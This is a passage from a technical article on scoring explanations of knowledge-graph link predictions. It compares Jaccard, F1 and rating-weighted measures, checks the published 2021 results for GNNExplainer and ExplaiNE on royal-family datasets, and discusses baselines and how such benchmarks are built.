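| Two wrong triples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer with twenty triples contains the full reason, but a reader would have to pick it out from eighteen distractors. F1 and Jaccard both rank this answer below the one with half the reason and one distractor. Someone with time to check a long list might prefer the longer answer, in which case recall is the more suitable measure.

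None of these measures gives credit for a partly correct triple. If an explainer returns (Louis XIV, hasParent, Louis XIII) instead of (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria), the triple counts as fully wrong, just like one about an unrelated family. Recall is undefined when $T$ is empty, so the scoring has to exclude base facts such as the hasParent triples.

### How F1 and Jaccard are related

F1 and Jaccard use the same three numbers, the sizes of the two sets and of their overlap. Write $h$ for the size of the overlap and $s$ for $|E| + |T|$. The union contains $s - h$ triples, because adding the two sizes counts the overlap twice. Therefore

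$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{s}, \qquad J = \frac{h}{s - h}$$

The first equation gives $h = sF_1/2$. Substituting this into the second gives $J = F_1/(2 - F_1)$, which rearranges to

$$F_1 = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

For the answer with one correct and one wrong triple, $J = 1/3$ and the formula gives $F_1 = 0.5$, as in the table. Because $F_1$ rises whenever $J$ rises, the two measures always rank explainers in the same order for a single link.

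Jaccard and F1 can still give different rankings of explainers when averaged over many links. Suppose every link has a two-triple ground truth. One explainer always returns four triples, including both correct ones, so its Jaccard score is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Another returns exactly the correct pair for 60% of the links and two wrong triples for the rest, so it averages 0.6 on both measures. The second explainer ranks higher on Jaccard but lower on F1, because F1 is higher than Jaccard for partly correct answers and equal to it for perfect and completely wrong ones.

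Jaccard can never be higher than precision or recall, which is useful for checking published results. If recall is 1, all of $T$ lies inside $E$, so the union of the two sets is $E$ and Jaccard equals precision. If recall is lower, the union is larger than $E$, so Jaccard is below precision (unless both are 0). The same argument with $T$ and $E$ swapped shows that Jaccard can never be higher than recall.

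When the ground truth is a single triple, as it is for marriages and successions, Jaccard equals precision for every answer. Recall is 1 if the explainer found the triple, and Jaccard and precision are both 0 if it did not.

### Three ways to average

Most experiments report one number for hundreds or thousands of links. The obvious method is to score each link and take the mean. Another is to pool the answers, dividing the total number of correct triples returned by the total number of triples returned. Suppose an explainer returns only the correct triple for one marriage, and the correct triple with 18 distractors for another. Its precision is 1 for the first and 1/19 for the second, so the mean is 0.53. The pooled precision is 2/20, or 0.1, because 19 of the 20 returned triples come from the second answer.

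Researchers can calculate F1 for each link and take the mean, or they can average precision and recall across links first and calculate F1 from those averages. Suppose an explainer always finds the whole reason, but returns it alone for half of the links and among twenty triples for the other half. The first method gives F1 scores of 1 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.59. The second gives an average precision of 0.55 and an average recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.71. The second method never gives a lower figure than the first, and the gap grows when precision varies a lot from link to link.

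### Explainers that return weights

GNNExplainer's weights and ExplaiNE's derivatives rank triples but don't select a set of them. Someone has to choose a cutoff, and the scores depend on that choice as well as on the explainer.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* keeps the top 25% of the nodes or links, which would be ten triples in a neighbourhood of 40. If the correct explanation has two triples, even a perfect ranking has a precision and a Jaccard score of only 0.2. An equally good ranking would score higher in a smaller neighbourhood.

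*Precision at k* is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted triples that are correct. It is convenient to set $k$ to the size of the ground truth, because precision and recall are then equal and a perfect ranking always scores 1. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses Jaccard in this way as its main measure, but on nodes instead of triples. This choice of $k$ helps the explainer somewhat, since the size of the correct explanation is unknown on real data. A good score shows that the explainer ranks the correct triples first, but not that it can determine how many to include.

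The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, avoids the cut altogether. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of distractors returned, as the cut moves down the list. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct triple has a higher weight than a randomly chosen distractor. With $D$ for the set of distractors and $w$ for the weights,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|D|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbb{1}[w_t > w_d]$$

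where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as one half. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 however large the neighbourhood is, so the score comes with its own reference point.

Easy distractors inflate the AUC. Suppose a neighbourhood has 20 triples, and an explainer ranks the two correct ones third and fourth. Each of them beats 16 of the 18 distractors, so the AUC is 0.89. If the neighbourhood had 80 more triples, all irrelevant and all ranked at the bottom, the AUC would be 0.98. In both cases the top two triples are distractors, so precision at 2 is 0. *B-cos GNNs* treats Jaccard as the more discriminating measure for this kind of comparison and reports AUC mainly for comparison with earlier work.

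### The 2021 results on the Royalty datasets

In 2021, Halliwell and colleagues tested GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE on Royalty-20k and Royalty-30k and scored the explanations with Jaccard. Both explainers used the same trained vectors, as Halliwell later noted, so differences between their scores do not come from differences between networks. The R-GCN's accuracy ranged from 0.703 on all of Royalty-30k to 0.802 on marriages, so it got about 20% to 30% of its predictions wrong. Halliwell and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these when scoring the explanations.

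| Links explained | Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasSpouse | GNNExplainer | 0.656 | 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.328 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.754 | 0.571 | 0.650 | 0.388 |
| hasSuccessor | GNNExplainer | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.307 | 0.178 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.319 | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.314 |
| hasPredecessor | GNNExplainer | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.308 | 0.178 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.366 | 0.363 |
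| hasGrandparent | GNNExplainer | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| All of Royalty-20k | GNNExplainer | 0.277 | 1.0 | 0.433 | 0.184 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.397 | 0.577 | 0.470 | 0.274 |
| All of Royalty-30k | GNNExplainer | 0.261 | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0.174 |
| | ExplaiNE | 0.363 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.216 |

At face value, ExplaiNE has a higher Jaccard score than GNNExplainer in every comparison, though the two are practically tied on grandparents, at 0.135 and 0.133. GNNExplainer always finds the full reason but also returns distractors, with up to 20 triples returned on average. Halliwell and colleagues say that it did not simply return the whole input graph, but they do not report the cut-off they applied to its weights. A stricter cut-off would have returned fewer distractors but might have missed some correct triples.

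The succession links show the trade-off between the two explainers most clearly. ExplaiNE's precision, recall and Jaccard are nearly equal there, as they would be if it usually returned a single triple and was right about a third of the time. GNNExplainer's scores imply that it returned at least five or six triples on average, always including the right one. ExplaiNE has a much higher Jaccard score, but a historian checking the answers by hand might well prefer GNNExplainer.

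In one example from Halliwell and colleagues, ExplaiNE had to explain the link for the marriage of Albert III, Count of Everstein, to Richeza of Poland. The correct explanation is the same marriage in the other direction, (Richeza of Poland, hasSpouse, Albert III). ExplaiNE instead returned the triple for Richeza's marriage to a king of León and Castile. This triple has the right relation and subject but doesn't show whether she married Albert, and it scores 0. The longer paper, *Linked Data Ground Truth for Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explanations*, also counts different types of error, in terms of both the data and its meaning.

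The hasSpouse figures are identical for the two datasets, including the R-GCN's accuracy. Halliwell and colleagues probably trained one network on the marriages alone and reported its scores twice. Identical scores would be surprising if they had trained a separate network on all the relations in each dataset, because one network would have seen the marriages alongside successions and the other alongside ancestors. In a follow-up, *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2022), they instead trained a single network on all relations and then sorted the results by relation.

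If the hasSpouse network was given only marriages, its explainers had an easy task. The data contains 3,763 marriages among 6,114 people, or about 1.2 per person. For a couple who each married once, the correct explanation is the only other triple that includes either of them.

### Testing the published table

GNNExplainer's average recall is 1.0 for every relation. Recall for a single link cannot exceed 1, so, apart from rounding, GNNExplainer found the full reason every time. Its Jaccard scores should then equal its precision. For hasSuccessor and hasPredecessor they nearly do, at 0.178 and 0.182. For hasSpouse, however, precision is 0.656, exactly twice the Jaccard score of 0.328. For hasGrandparent, Jaccard is 0.133 and precision is 0.067, which is impossible if the same answers were scored consistently, because Jaccard is never higher than precision.

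Different kinds of average in the two columns could explain either row, but no single choice explains both. When recall is always 1 and every ground truth has the same size, a link-by-link mean is at least as high as a pooled score, because pooling gives long answers more weight. The hasSpouse row would therefore make sense if precision were a link-by-link mean and Jaccard a pooled score, but the hasGrandparent row would need the reverse.

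The reported size of the explanations provides another check on the hasGrandparent scores. If GNNExplainer always returned both hasParent triples, a precision of 0.067 would require an average of at least 2/0.067, or about 30, triples per explanation, but the highest average Halliwell and colleagues report is 20. A Jaccard score of 0.133 would require an average of at least 15, which is consistent with that maximum. The precision figure is therefore probably the wrong one.

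ExplaiNE's hasSpouse row is also inconsistent. Each marriage has a one-triple explanation, so Jaccard should again equal precision, but the table gives a Jaccard of 0.388 and a precision of 0.754. Precision should also be no higher than recall, since an answer containing the correct triple has a recall of 1 and a precision of at most 1, and any other answer scores 0 on both. Yet recall is only 0.571. Precision could exceed recall if ExplaiNE sometimes returned nothing and the precision average left out those cases, but the figures would still conflict. A Jaccard of 0.388 would then mean that only about 51% of the answers contained any triples, while a recall of 0.571 means that 57% contained the correct one.

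The F1 column is easier to reconstruct, because all twelve values match the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside them to within 0.001. Halliwell and colleagues therefore appear to have averaged precision and recall first and then computed F1 from those averages, which tends to give higher figures. Their paper does not explain how they calculated any of the averages, and the cause of the contradictions remains unknown. The datasets are public, so other researchers could train a new R-GCN and repeat the scoring. Shared software would make such problems easier to trace. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* includes code for its measures. *GRainsaCK* (2025) is a software library for testing explanations of link predictions, and it includes two datasets, FRUNI and FTREE, whose correct explanations come from rules.

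### Is F1 unsuitable?

Halliwell and colleagues found that GNNExplainer scores higher than ExplaiNE on F1 but lower on Jaccard for hasSpouse, hasGrandparent and Royalty-30k as a whole. They attributed its higher F1 to its high recall and concluded that "the F1 metric is not appropriate for this task."

For a single link, this cannot be a reason to prefer Jaccard, because it and F1 always rank answers in the same order. Any difference in ranking must come from averaging across links or from an error. Averaging precision and recall before combining them probably did favour GNNExplainer, whose recall never varies, but calculating F1 for each link before averaging would fix that.

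The disagreements also occur only where the table's figures are inconsistent. On the succession links, where the figures are consistent to within 0.005, ExplaiNE is ahead on both measures. The evidence against F1 comes from the hasSpouse and hasGrandparent rows and from the dataset that combines them. For hasSpouse, even the ranking is uncertain. If the precision column is correct, the Jaccard scores should be 0.754 for ExplaiNE and 0.656 for GNNExplainer. But if ExplaiNE's recall of 0.571 is correct, its Jaccard score can be at most 0.571, and GNNExplainer would be ahead.

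Jaccard is still a reasonable choice, and so is F1 if researchers calculate it separately for each link. With either score, they should also report precision, recall and the average number of triples returned, because a short explanation that is often wrong can get the same combined score as a long one that always contains the reason.

The scores for grandparents are low however this is resolved. Both explainers have a Jaccard score of about 0.13 there, only slightly better than the twenty-triple answer in the first table, and their precision is lower still.

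### What would a simple method score?

A score of 0.3 or 0.13 is hard to interpret without a much simpler method's score to compare it with. Halliwell and colleagues compared the two explainers only with each other.

On Royalty-20k, a method written in one line of code would score 1 on all four measures, because every planted rule explains a link by its inverse. The method would explain a marriage by returning the same marriage in the other direction, and a hasSuccessor link by returning the matching hasPredecessor link, or vice versa. By comparison, GNNExplainer has a Jaccard score of 0.184 and ExplaiNE has 0.274.

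The method needs to choose the right relation. Catherine the Great was both the wife and the successor of Peter III. A cruder version that explained the succession with every triple from Catherine to Peter would return two triples, one of them a distractor, and score 0.5 on Jaccard.

Grandparent links are slightly harder to explain. A simple method returns the shortest path between the two people, leaving out the link to be explained. From Marie Anne to Anne of Austria, the two hasParent triples form a path of length 2. But if the graph also lists Louis XIII as Marie Anne's grandfather and Anne as his wife, there is a second path of the same length. A method that accepts only hasParent triples, which is the planted rule itself, would avoid this ambiguity and would again be perfect for every link with a single derivation. According to Halliwell, nobody had tested rule-based methods on these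 datasets as of autumn 2021.

These methods don't use the neural network, so their perfect scores show that an explainer could do very well on these datasets without using the model it is supposed to explain. The perfect scores also make the actual results look worse, since both explainers had access to the network and still scored far lower than a lookup.

A random choice is a useful lower reference point. Suppose there are $n$ candidate triples, $t$ of them correct, and a program picks $k$ at random. Its expected precision is $t/n$ and its expected recall is $k/n$. With ten candidates, two of them correct, and two picks, there are 45 possible pairs. One pair is fully correct and 16 contain one correct triple, so the expected Jaccard score is

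$$\frac{1}{45} \cdot 1 + \frac{16}{45} \cdot \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.14$$

This is about what both explainers scored on grandparents. With 20 candidates, the expected score would be only 0.07. So whether the explainers did better than chance depends on the number of candidate triples, which Halliwell and colleagues do not report.

Another useful baseline would be a program that returns every nearby triple. In a neighbourhood of 15 triples that includes both correct ones, it would have a recall of 1 and a Jaccard score of 2/15, or 0.133, the same as GNNExplainer's published scores for grandparents. GNNExplainer did not return the whole graph, but it may have removed little from the part that the R-GCN uses for a given prediction. Comparing its answers with that full neighbourhood would show how much it removed.

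Kang and colleagues used a random baseline in their film test. They measured genre overlap with Jaccard similarity and compared ExplaiNE's average with 50 random selections of five films the same user had watched. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue, in *Evaluation d'explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances*, call this a very limited test that does not transfer easily to other tasks or graphs. The random selections did at least show how much of the overlap would arise by chance.

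*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* compares explainers with random selections of nodes, links and node features. It warns that such trivial methods can recover the ground truth in some existing datasets. In one test of how faithfully explainers identify the node features that a network uses, the best explainer beat random selection by only 0.001.

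## What if a link has several correct reasons?

In the 2021 test, each answer is scored against a single recorded derivation. This works for the Royalty datasets because they leave out most family relations, but in a fuller family graph, most links have several derivations.

Princess Marie Anne had a brother, the Grand Dauphin. A graph that lists siblings can therefore contain these two triples:

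- (Princess Marie Anne, hasBrother, Grand Dauphin)
- (Grand Dauphin, hasGrandparent, Anne of Austria)

Together they are a good reason to believe that Anne was Marie Anne's grandmother, and neither is one of the two hasParent triples used as the explanation so far. A hasChild relation would add more derivations, because the steps from Marie Anne to Louis XIV and from Louis XIV to Anne could each appear as hasParent or, in the other direction, as hasChild. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 versions of the chain, which all express the same evidence in different triples. The route through the brother uses different evidence.

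If the record contains only the two hasParent triples, an explainer that returns the two triples about the brother scores 0 on every measure. If every link had six derivations with no triples in common, and the record held only one of them, an explainer that always returned one full derivation, chosen uniformly at random, would average only 1/6, or about 0.17. A worse explainer could score higher by returning the recorded kind of derivation more often.

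### FrenchRoyalty-200k

In December 2021, Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue published a dataset with several explanations per link, FrenchRoyalty-200k, in *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations for Relational Graph Convolutional Network*. They knew of no earlier dataset of this type. They took facts about French royalty from DBpedia, limited the graph to six family relations, and wrote several rules for each:

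| Relation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| hasSpouse | 3 |
| hasGrandparent | 6 |
| hasBrother | 7 |
| hasSister | 7 |
| hasChild | 9 |
| hasParent | 9 |

These are kinds of explanation, and a particular link can have more or fewer derivations. For example, someone with five brothers may have five derivations that go through a brother, and an only child has none.

Halliwell and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. A *logical derivation* rule is always true. For example, if Anne of Austria has the child Louis XIV, then Louis XIV has the parent Anne of Austria. A *partial explanation* rule may need extra information, such as someone's gender. Elisabeth of France has the brother Louis XIII, but he does not have the brother Elisabeth, since she was his sister. Philippe has the brother Louis XIV, and here the reverse is also true, but only because Philippe was a man, and none of the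 six relations directly specifies gender.

Ordinary forward chaining would derive false triples from partial rules. Halliwell and colleagues therefore let a partial rule apply only when its conclusion is already in the graph, either as an original fact or as the result of another rule. The rule then records an explanation but adds no triple to the graph. "Louis XIII has brother Elisabeth" never appears, because no other rule or source supplies it.

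In the Royalty datasets, a ground-truth explanation guarantees its link, given the rules, while a partial explanation only makes the link more likely. Including partial explanations is sensible because a neural network can learn tendencies as well as strict rules, but it means an explainer can get credit for returning triples that do not guarantee the link.

The size of the dataset is unclear. Gandon and colleagues report more than 200,000 triples, but the version in *GRainsaCK*, the software library for testing explanations, has 2,125 entities and 12,357 triples, about a sixteenth as many. The larger figure may come from counting a triple again for every explanation it belongs to, which may also be true of the Royalty-30k table. Or the library may contain only part of the data. When comparing results on this dataset, it helps to check which version each experiment used.

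### Ratings from 42 people

Some of the recorded explanations are easier to understand than others. Halliwell points out that ordinary precision and recall give a perfect score to any answer that exactly matches a recorded explanation, even an unintuitive one. This could mislead practitioners into thinking the explainer had given a good explanation.

The researchers asked other people to rate how intuitive each kind of explanation was, to avoid relying on their own opinions. The 42 respondents were of 11 nationalities, and some but not all had a background in computer science. The researchers averaged the ratings for each kind of explanation, scaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and rounded them to the nearest tenth. Every derivation of the same kind has the resulting score as its weight, whichever people in the graph it concerns.

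The measures that use these weights come from research on document search. Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2002), in *Using graded relevance assessments in IR evaluation*, argued that a search method deserves credit for finding highly relevant documents, and that dividing documents only into relevant and irrelevant hides this ability. Their *generalized precision* and *generalized recall* weight each document by its degree of relevance.

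Halliwell and colleagues' two-page paper describes their adaptation in words. One straightforward way to write it as a formula is to give every triple a relevance. Let a link have derivations $T_1, \dots, T_m$ with ratings $w_1, \dots, w_m$. The relevance $r(t)$ of a triple $t$ is the highest rating of any derivation that contains it, or 0 if none does. For an explainer's answer $E$,

$$gP = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} r(t)}{|E|}, \qquad gR = \frac{\sum_{t \in E} r(t)}{\sum_{t \in T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_m} r(t)}$$

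If all ratings are 1, these are ordinary precision and recall, with every triple in any derivation counted as correct. Generalized F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The researchers also introduced *max-Jaccard*, which ignores the ratings. It compares the answer with each derivation in turn and keeps the best score:

$$J_{\max} = \max_{i} \frac{|E \cap T_i|}{|E \cup T_i|}$$

For a worked example, suppose the link between Marie Anne and Anne of Austria has only two derivations, the two hasParent triples with a rating of 0.9 and the two triples about the brother with a rating of 0.3. (These ratings are invented.) An explainer that returns the hasParent triples has a generalized precision of (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. The relevances of all four triples add up to 2.4, so its generalized recall is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. Its max-Jaccard is 1, because the answer matches one derivation exactly. Other answers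 score as follows:

| Explainer's answer | Generalized precision | Generalized recall | Generalized F1 | Max-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hasParent triples | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Both triples about the brother | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1 |
| All four triples | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One triple from each derivation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| One hasParent triple and one distractor | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

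The fourth answer could consist of the facts that Louis XIV was Marie Anne's parent and that Anne was the Grand Dauphin's grandmother. These two triples share no person, so they do not connect Marie Anne to Anne. Yet the answer's generalized F1 is twice that of the complete explanation through the brother. Max-Jaccard correctly scores the complete explanation higher.

The published scores suggest that Halliwell and colleagues may have applied the ratings differently. For grandparent links, generalized precision and generalized recall are both 0.129 for GNNExplainer and both 0.177 for ExplaiNE. This would be quite a coincidence under the formulas above, but it would follow if they compared each answer with one derivation of the same size and multiplied ordinary precision and recall by that derivation's rating. In the example, the explanation through the brother would then score 0.3 on both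 measures. The disconnected answer would score 0.45 if they compared it with the hasParent derivation, so it would still score higher.

Ratings can also make a score more lenient. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026) uses generalized precision to evaluate programs that assign subject terms to scientific literature. A term that matches the reference list gets full credit, and a term that is not on the list gets credit equal to its relevance rating. In FrenchRoyalty-200k, by contrast, the ratings lower the score of answers that match the record exactly.

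### The 2021 results with several explanations

Halliwell and colleagues trained one R-GCN on all six relations and tested the same two explainers as on the Royalty datasets. The R-GCN's overall accuracy was 0.81.

| Links explained | R-GCN accuracy | Generalized F1: GNNExplainer | Generalized F1: ExplaiNE | Max-Jaccard: GNNExplainer | Max-Jaccard: ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasSpouse | 0.786 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
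| hasBrother | 0.878 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.270 |
| hasSister | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.237 |
| hasGrandparent | 0.822 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| hasChild | 0.804 | 0.114 | 0.180 | 0.125 | 0.187 |
| hasParent | 0.800 | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| All links | 0.810 | 0.114 | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.174 |

ExplaiNE scored higher than GNNExplainer on every measure for every relation. These figures have fewer internal inconsistencies than those for the Royalty datasets. Every generalized F1 is equal to or slightly below the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, as we would expect if the researchers calculated F1 for each link before averaging.

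Both explainers had low scores, even though max-Jaccard gives credit for matching any of several correct answers. For marriages, GNNExplainer's Jaccard score was 0.328 on the Royalty datasets and its max-Jaccard here is 0.066, but the two tests differ in too many ways to compare these scores directly. The new network learned six relations at once, so each marriage has more distractors around it. The cut-off for GNNExplainer's weights also seems to have changed. Its recall was 1.0 for every relation in the earlier test, while its generalized recall here is 0.121, so it must have returned far fewer of the correct triples.

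Max-Jaccard also needs a different reference point for chance. In the previous example of a random baseline, a program that picked two of ten triples at random had an expected Jaccard score of 0.14 when there was one correct pair. If the ten triples contain three correct pairs with no triples in common, then 3 of the 45 possible picks are complete explanations, 36 contain part of one, and 6 contain only distractors. The expected max-Jaccard is

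$$\frac{3}{45} \cdot 1 + \frac{36}{45} \cdot \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

An explanation method is therefore more likely to score well by luck on links with many derivations. This makes the table's rows hard to compare, since marriages have the fewest kinds of explanation and also the lowest max-Jaccard scores. The researchers again give no random baseline.

When Halliwell and colleagues examined the errors, they found that both explainers tended to return explanations with the most common ratings rather than the highest. An explainer whose choices did not depend on intuitiveness would do the same. If five of a link's nine derivations were rated 0.6 and only one was rated 0.9, picking at random would give a 0.6 explanation more than half of the time. Neither explainer has access to the ratings, so there was little reason to expect anything else. To show that the explainers return mediocre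 explanations more often than chance would, the researchers would have to compare the ratings of the returned explanations with the ratings of all those available for the same links.

The low scores also don't show whether the explainers failed or the R-GCN had not learned the relevant patterns. In response to these difficulties, a follow-up, *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2022), supplied the known explanations to the R-GCN itself.

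### Should human ratings count?

Suppose an R-GCN predicts that Anne is Marie Anne's grandmother entirely because of the two triples about the brother. One explainer correctly returns those triples and gets a generalized precision of 0.3. Another returns the two hasParent triples, which had no influence on the prediction, and gets 0.9. The faithful explainer scores lower because the ratings reflect plausibility, so a developer who used generalized F1 to choose between the two would pick the unfaithful one. Max-Jaccard gives both explanations a score of 1, so it doesn't rank the unfaithful one higher, but it doesn't detect it either.

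The low rating could be useful information. If a network relies on a strange route, someone looking for its mistakes needs to see that route.

The ratings make more sense for Halliwell and colleagues' purpose, since people have to read the explanations, and a correct one is of little use if the reader can't follow it. A network may also rely on several sets of facts at once, each sufficient for the prediction. An explainer can then choose the most intuitive set without being less faithful to the network. Asking 42 people also shows what is intuitive better than letting three researchers decide, although family relations are an unusually easy subject for such a survey. For a graph of proteins or financial transactions, the raters would need expert knowledge. *GRainsaCK* notes that the manual work makes this method hard to use on a large scale.

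Asking people to judge faithfulness directly does not solve the problem. In a survey for *KGExplainer* (2024), respondents saw a predicted family link with explanations from four methods, and chose the one that best showed why the model had predicted it. Of 78 answers, 65 favoured the KGExplainer method. Respondents could not look inside the model, so their answers show which explanation they found most convincing. *KGExplainer* treats the result as evidence that people can understand its explanations, which is more defensible than treating it as evidence of faithfulness.

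*LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) scores explanations with a guessing task instead of opinions. A large language model, acting as the reader, tries to guess which entity the link predictor will name, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Barile and colleagues report overall agreement with human evaluations, and found that explanations with a single fact worked best.

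An advantage of this test is that the reader must predict the model's output, whether or not it is true. But a fact can help the reader guess the output without having influenced the model. For the query (Princess Marie Anne, hasGrandparent, ?), the triple (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria) contains the answer's name, which may be all the reader needs. This might be one reason single facts did so well.

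The test measures something different from intuitiveness, too. *GRainsaCK* uses FrenchRoyalty-200k to check the language model's scores, and converts the human ratings into the same three values by dividing them at quantiles. A very intuitive explanation can score 0 on the guessing task because the reader already knew the answer. So we should expect some disagreement between the human ratings and the model's scores even if the language model imitates people perfectly.

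It seems best to keep the qualities separate. *LinkLogic* (2024), which introduced another benchmark based on family relations, assesses the fidelity, selectivity and relevance of explanations. With FrenchRoyalty-200k, researchers could use max-Jaccard to measure correctness and list the average rating of the matched explanations beside it. A low average would then be a finding about the network or the explainer, without lowering the correctness score.

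### Any reason, every reason, or only one

Without ratings, there are three simple ways to handle several derivations. One is to accept any complete derivation. This suits most explainers, which are designed to find facts that are enough for the prediction. Max-Jaccard is a version of this rule that gives partial credit and penalises distractors. A stricter version would give no credit for incomplete answers, so the answer with one triple from each derivation would score 0. Neither version shows whether the explainer returned the derivation that the network used.

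Another option is to require the explainer to return every derivation. This suits someone who wants to know whether a prediction depends on a doubtful fact. Suppose the graph contains all four versions of the chain through Louis XIV and the route through the brother. Deleting one hasParent triple leaves at least three derivations intact. Eliminating every derivation requires deleting at least three triples, namely both versions of one parent-child step and one of the two triples about the brother. An explainer that returned only one derivation would not show this.

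The disadvantage is that answers become long, so the scoring favours explainers that return many triples. The five derivations in this example contain six different triples, and a person with many siblings would have many more. GNNExplainer also limits the size of an explanation, which makes it harder to return a complete answer. An explainer that found one derivation perfectly would have low recall, even though it did what its designers intended.

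The last option is to remove ambiguous links, so that ordinary Jaccard and F1 apply. This gives the clearest scores and works well when few links are affected, as with children of siblings in Royalty-30k. In a graph like FrenchRoyalty-200k, it would remove much of the data, since a parent link can be explained both by a matching hasChild triple and by any sibling whose parents are listed. To leave one reason per link, the builder would have to drop whole relations, as Halliwell and colleagues did for the Royalty datasets.

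## How can a benchmark be made harder in a controlled way?

In the 2021 test on the Royalty datasets, GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE both scored much lower on grandparent links than on marriages, but the scores don't show why. The explanation for a grandparent link has two triples instead of one, and one of them doesn't include the grandchild. There may also be more distractors nearby. With an adjustable generator, researchers can change one of these properties at a time. The main settings are the distance between the predicted link and its evidence, the number of distractors, the amount of noise, and the size of the graph.

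### Evidence that does not touch the predicted link

*FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability* (Martin, Besold and Kumari, 2023) introduced two datasets for testing distance, that is, whether explainers can spot predictions that rely on "indirectly connected links". FRUNI models relationships among university students, and FTREE models family trees. Both use hand-written rules to identify the triples behind each generated link, and users can set the noise level and graph size. The paper tested four recent explainers, but its abstract does not name them or give any scores. *GRainsaCK* later put both datasets in the same library as several explainers, but it uses them to check its language-model reader and reports no explainer scores on them.

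For some explainers, we can work out the best possible score without an experiment, because they can only return triples from a limited set. Kelpie, an explainer for embedding models, first collects every triple that has the prediction's subject at either end. It keeps the most promising of these, combines them into possible explanations, and partly retrains the model to see which combination matters most. Its successor, Kelpie++, starts from the same triples, and ExplaiNE's shortcut version has a similar restriction.

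Take the link between Louis XIV and his great-grandfather Philip II of Spain, and suppose the planted rule is a chain of three hasParent triples:

1. (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria)
2. (Anne of Austria, hasParent, Philip III)
3. (Philip III, hasParent, Philip II)

A search that starts from Louis XIV can find triple 1 but not the others. Searching around Philip II as well would find triple 3, but not triple 2, which includes neither man.

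In general, suppose the derivation is a chain of $n$ triples through different entities, and only $h$ of them are on the explainer's list. Its best possible answer consists of those $h$ triples and nothing else. The recall and Jaccard score are then $h/n$, and F1 is $2h/(h+n)$. This gives the following upper limits:

| Triples in the chain | Jaccard, subject only | F1, subject only | Jaccard, both entities | F1, both entities |
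|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

These limits hold no matter how well the explainer ranks its candidates or what the model used. They are always above 0 because the subject of a rule's conclusion must also appear in its conditions, so at least one triple in every derivation includes the subject. A benchmark can make the failure more visible by giving credit only for complete derivations, or by separately reporting recall for the triples that include neither entity, on which all of these explainers score 0.

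A random baseline can hide the problem if it has the same restriction. *GRainsaCK* includes baselines that pick random triples that involve the subject, the relation or the object of the prediction. On a three-step chain, Kelpie could easily beat a baseline that picks randomly from the subject's triples, even though neither method can find more than a third of the evidence.

Distance probably doesn't fully explain ExplaiNE's poor results on grandparents. If Halliwell and colleagues used ExplaiNE's shortcut, its recall could have been at most 0.5. Its actual recall was 0.135, so it must also have missed many triples it could have found.

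A longer chain makes the task harder for the network, too. In an R-GCN with $L$ layers, the subject's vector collects messages across the first $L$ triples of the chain, and the object's vector collects them across the last $L$. If the chain has more than $2L$ triples, messages from the middle reach neither vector. For a two-layer network, the limit is four triples. With a chain of five, an explainer could get a perfect score only by returning a triple that the network did not use when computing the prediction. Builders who want to test explainers on an R-GCN should therefore keep the chain to at most $2L$ triples. Embedding models have no such fixed limit, because repeated training updates can spread information along a chain of any length.

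### Planted paths in PaGE-Link

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated distance differently in *PaGE-Link*. Their explainer returns only paths that connect the two nodes of a predicted link, and they built two datasets with planted paths to test it. In both datasets, a path counts as a reason if it is short and avoids nodes with many links, and no rule specifies particular relations.

The first dataset, AugCitation, starts from a real citation network with authors, papers, references and fields of study. The builders added a "likes" link between an author and a paper if a path of at most three links connected them and no node in between had a degree (number of links) above 30. These paths are the ground truth. If more than five paths qualified, the builders kept the five with the lowest total node degree.

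The second dataset, UserItemAttr, imitates an online shop and is fully synthetic. The generator works as follows:

1. Connect items to random attributes, such as "vanilla".
2. Connect users to random attributes that they secretly prefer.
3. Pick some items for each user, and add a "buys" link if the item has an attribute that the user prefers.
4. Add more "buys" links where a similar user bought the same item.
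5. Delete the secret preferences.
6. Add "likes" links by the same path rule as in AugCitation, with a maximum degree of 15.

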